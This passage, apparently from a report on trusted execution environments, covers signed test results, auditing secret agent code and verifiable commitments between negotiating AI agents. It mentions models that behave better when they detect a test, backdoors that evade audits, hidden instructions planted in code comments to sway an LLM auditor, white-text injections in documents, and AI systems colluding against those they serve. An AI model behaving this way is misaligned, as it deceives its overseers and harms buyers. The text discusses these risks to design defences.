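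This works for promises that a few lines of code can express, such as "Never pay more than $5.00", as long as the program also counts delivery charges. A few lines of code can't express "Negotiate in the customer's interest", and a rule that depends on another model's judgement brings back the original difficulty. For this reason, Jin and colleagues warned against treating proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

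### Signed test results

When reading an agent's code can't show whether it will keep a promise, the next best evidence is a test of the model it runs. A company can easily test one model and serve another, or report a better score than it got. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a TEE to prevent both. The method also works when the model's owner won't show the auditor the weights and the auditor won't show the owner the test questions.

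The TEE starts a public program and creates an encryption key. The owner and the auditor each verify the TEE's attestation report and then upload their secrets encrypted. The program runs the test in a sandbox, where neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the system, and releases only one overall result. The hardware signs a record of the result and the hashes of the model, test code and questions, and a public log stores the record. Later, when a customer uses the model, another TEE loads it only if its hash matches the one in the record. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the prompt, the answer, the model and its test score.

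Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, on the same kind of Amazon enclave that Proof-of-Guardrail used. Running the model there cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU, and produced fewer than two tokens a second. Most of the extra cost and slowness came from running without a GPU. They expect that using a protected GPU would cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use, and the small slowdown that Cai and colleagues measured on an H100 suggests it could cost less.

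The record makes a test score as reliable as the hardware, which is better than relying on a figure the company publishes itself. Keeping the questions secret stops the owner from training the model to pass, but customers can't see them either, so they have to trust the auditor to have written a good test. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype had to use a 4-bit copy of the model, which scored 51.4% on a general exam, while a 16-bit copy on a GPU scored 58.9%. Their method lets the owner test the compressed model but serve the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. Compression can change an agent's conduct considerably, as the results for Gemma's tool calls showed, so customers should ask for a test of the version they will use.

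The test also has to resemble the agent's real work. A good exam score is weak evidence of how the model will negotiate when it runs with Tallow's prompt and tools, and a model that can detect a test may behave better during it than afterwards. The test would also miss a backdoor of the first kind that Goldwasser and her co-authors describe, because the questions wouldn't contain the signature that activates it.

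### Auditing secret code

If Tallow also wants to keep its prompt and negotiating code secret, it could submit them to an auditor program inside a TEE. Anyone can read the auditor program's rules, but only the program has access to Tallow's code. It checks, for example, that every route to the order form passes through the price limit and that the prompt doesn't favour any supplier. It then publishes a signed "pass" or "fail" along with the hash of what it inspected. If Tallow's running agent later reports the same hash, the gate makers know that it is running the code that passed, although they have never seen that code.

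The audit is then only as reliable as the auditor program. Fixed rules can check whether code calls a certain function, but an auditor that judges whether a prompt is fair would probably have to be a language model. Tallow could hide an instruction to that model in a comment in its code. It could also test versions of a bad prompt on a private copy of the auditor until one passes, as a developer can with a public guardrail.

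A verdict also reveals something about the secret. If the supplier could ask the auditor program any yes-or-no question about the firm's order, nine questions would be enough to find a price limit between $3.00 and $7.00 to the cent, because nine answers can distinguish 512 possibilities and there are only 401 prices. The parties should therefore agree in advance on a few questions.

Bicakci's design for grant evaluation adds a useful safeguard. When the agency adopts its scoring policy, it signs a list of hashes of the approved model, rules and prompt, and puts the list in a public log. It can't change the policy after seeing the proposals and claim that the new version had always applied. Tallow could do the same with its secret prompt, which would let an auditor settle a dispute months later. Bicakci points out that the agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains its own list of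 what counts as correct, and would prefer an independent body to maintain it.

The design also deals with hidden instructions in applicants' documents, such as white text on a white page. Before the model reads a proposal, a program removes invisible content and reports anything suspicious. The record contains a hash of the original file and another of the cleaned text, so an auditor can repeat the cleaning and see whether the agency removed anything else. A purchasing agent could treat suppliers' quotations the same way. Bicakci accepts that no set of cleaning rules will catch every trick. A human panel makes the funding decision and logs its disagreements with the model, and over time these disagreements give some evidence about the model's quality.

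### Stronger promises and stronger threats

A counterparty that can verify promises can also verify threats. Tennenholtz proved that programs that read each other can sustain any outcome of the players' strategies in which each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold it to, and many of these outcomes are unfair. In the scheduling game, the supplier's program could cooperate half the time if the firm's program always cooperates, and always defect otherwise. If the firm accepts these terms, it gains 1.5 on average and the supplier gains 4. The firm does best to accept, because it would get at most 1 by refusing.

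A supplier could similarly prove that its sales agent will never go below $4.95. If the gate makers still prefer a deal to no deal, they pay $4.95. But if their own agent provably refuses to pay more than $4.20, the two commitments rule out any deal, even if both companies would have been happy with $4.50.

Leskelä suggests that verification may help promises more than threats, because it usually takes some effort from both sides and the target of a threat can refuse to take part. The gate makers could have their agent check suppliers' claims about delivery and confidentiality but ignore any proof that a price is final. If enough buyers did this, suppliers would gain little from such proofs. Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic mechanisms, which suit threats well and are easy to understand. A fixed minimum price is a very simple commitment, so the exception may apply to it.

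Agents can also use verified commitments to cooperate against the people they work for or sell to. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems colluding when they are supposed to check each other's work. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives an older example from commerce. If every seller promises to match any competitor's lower price, a seller that cuts its price wins no customers, because the others' prices fall too. No seller has a reason to cut, so all can charge what a monopolist would. If hinge suppliers could verify each other's pricing programs, they could more easily believe such promises, and the gate makers would pay more for their hinges.
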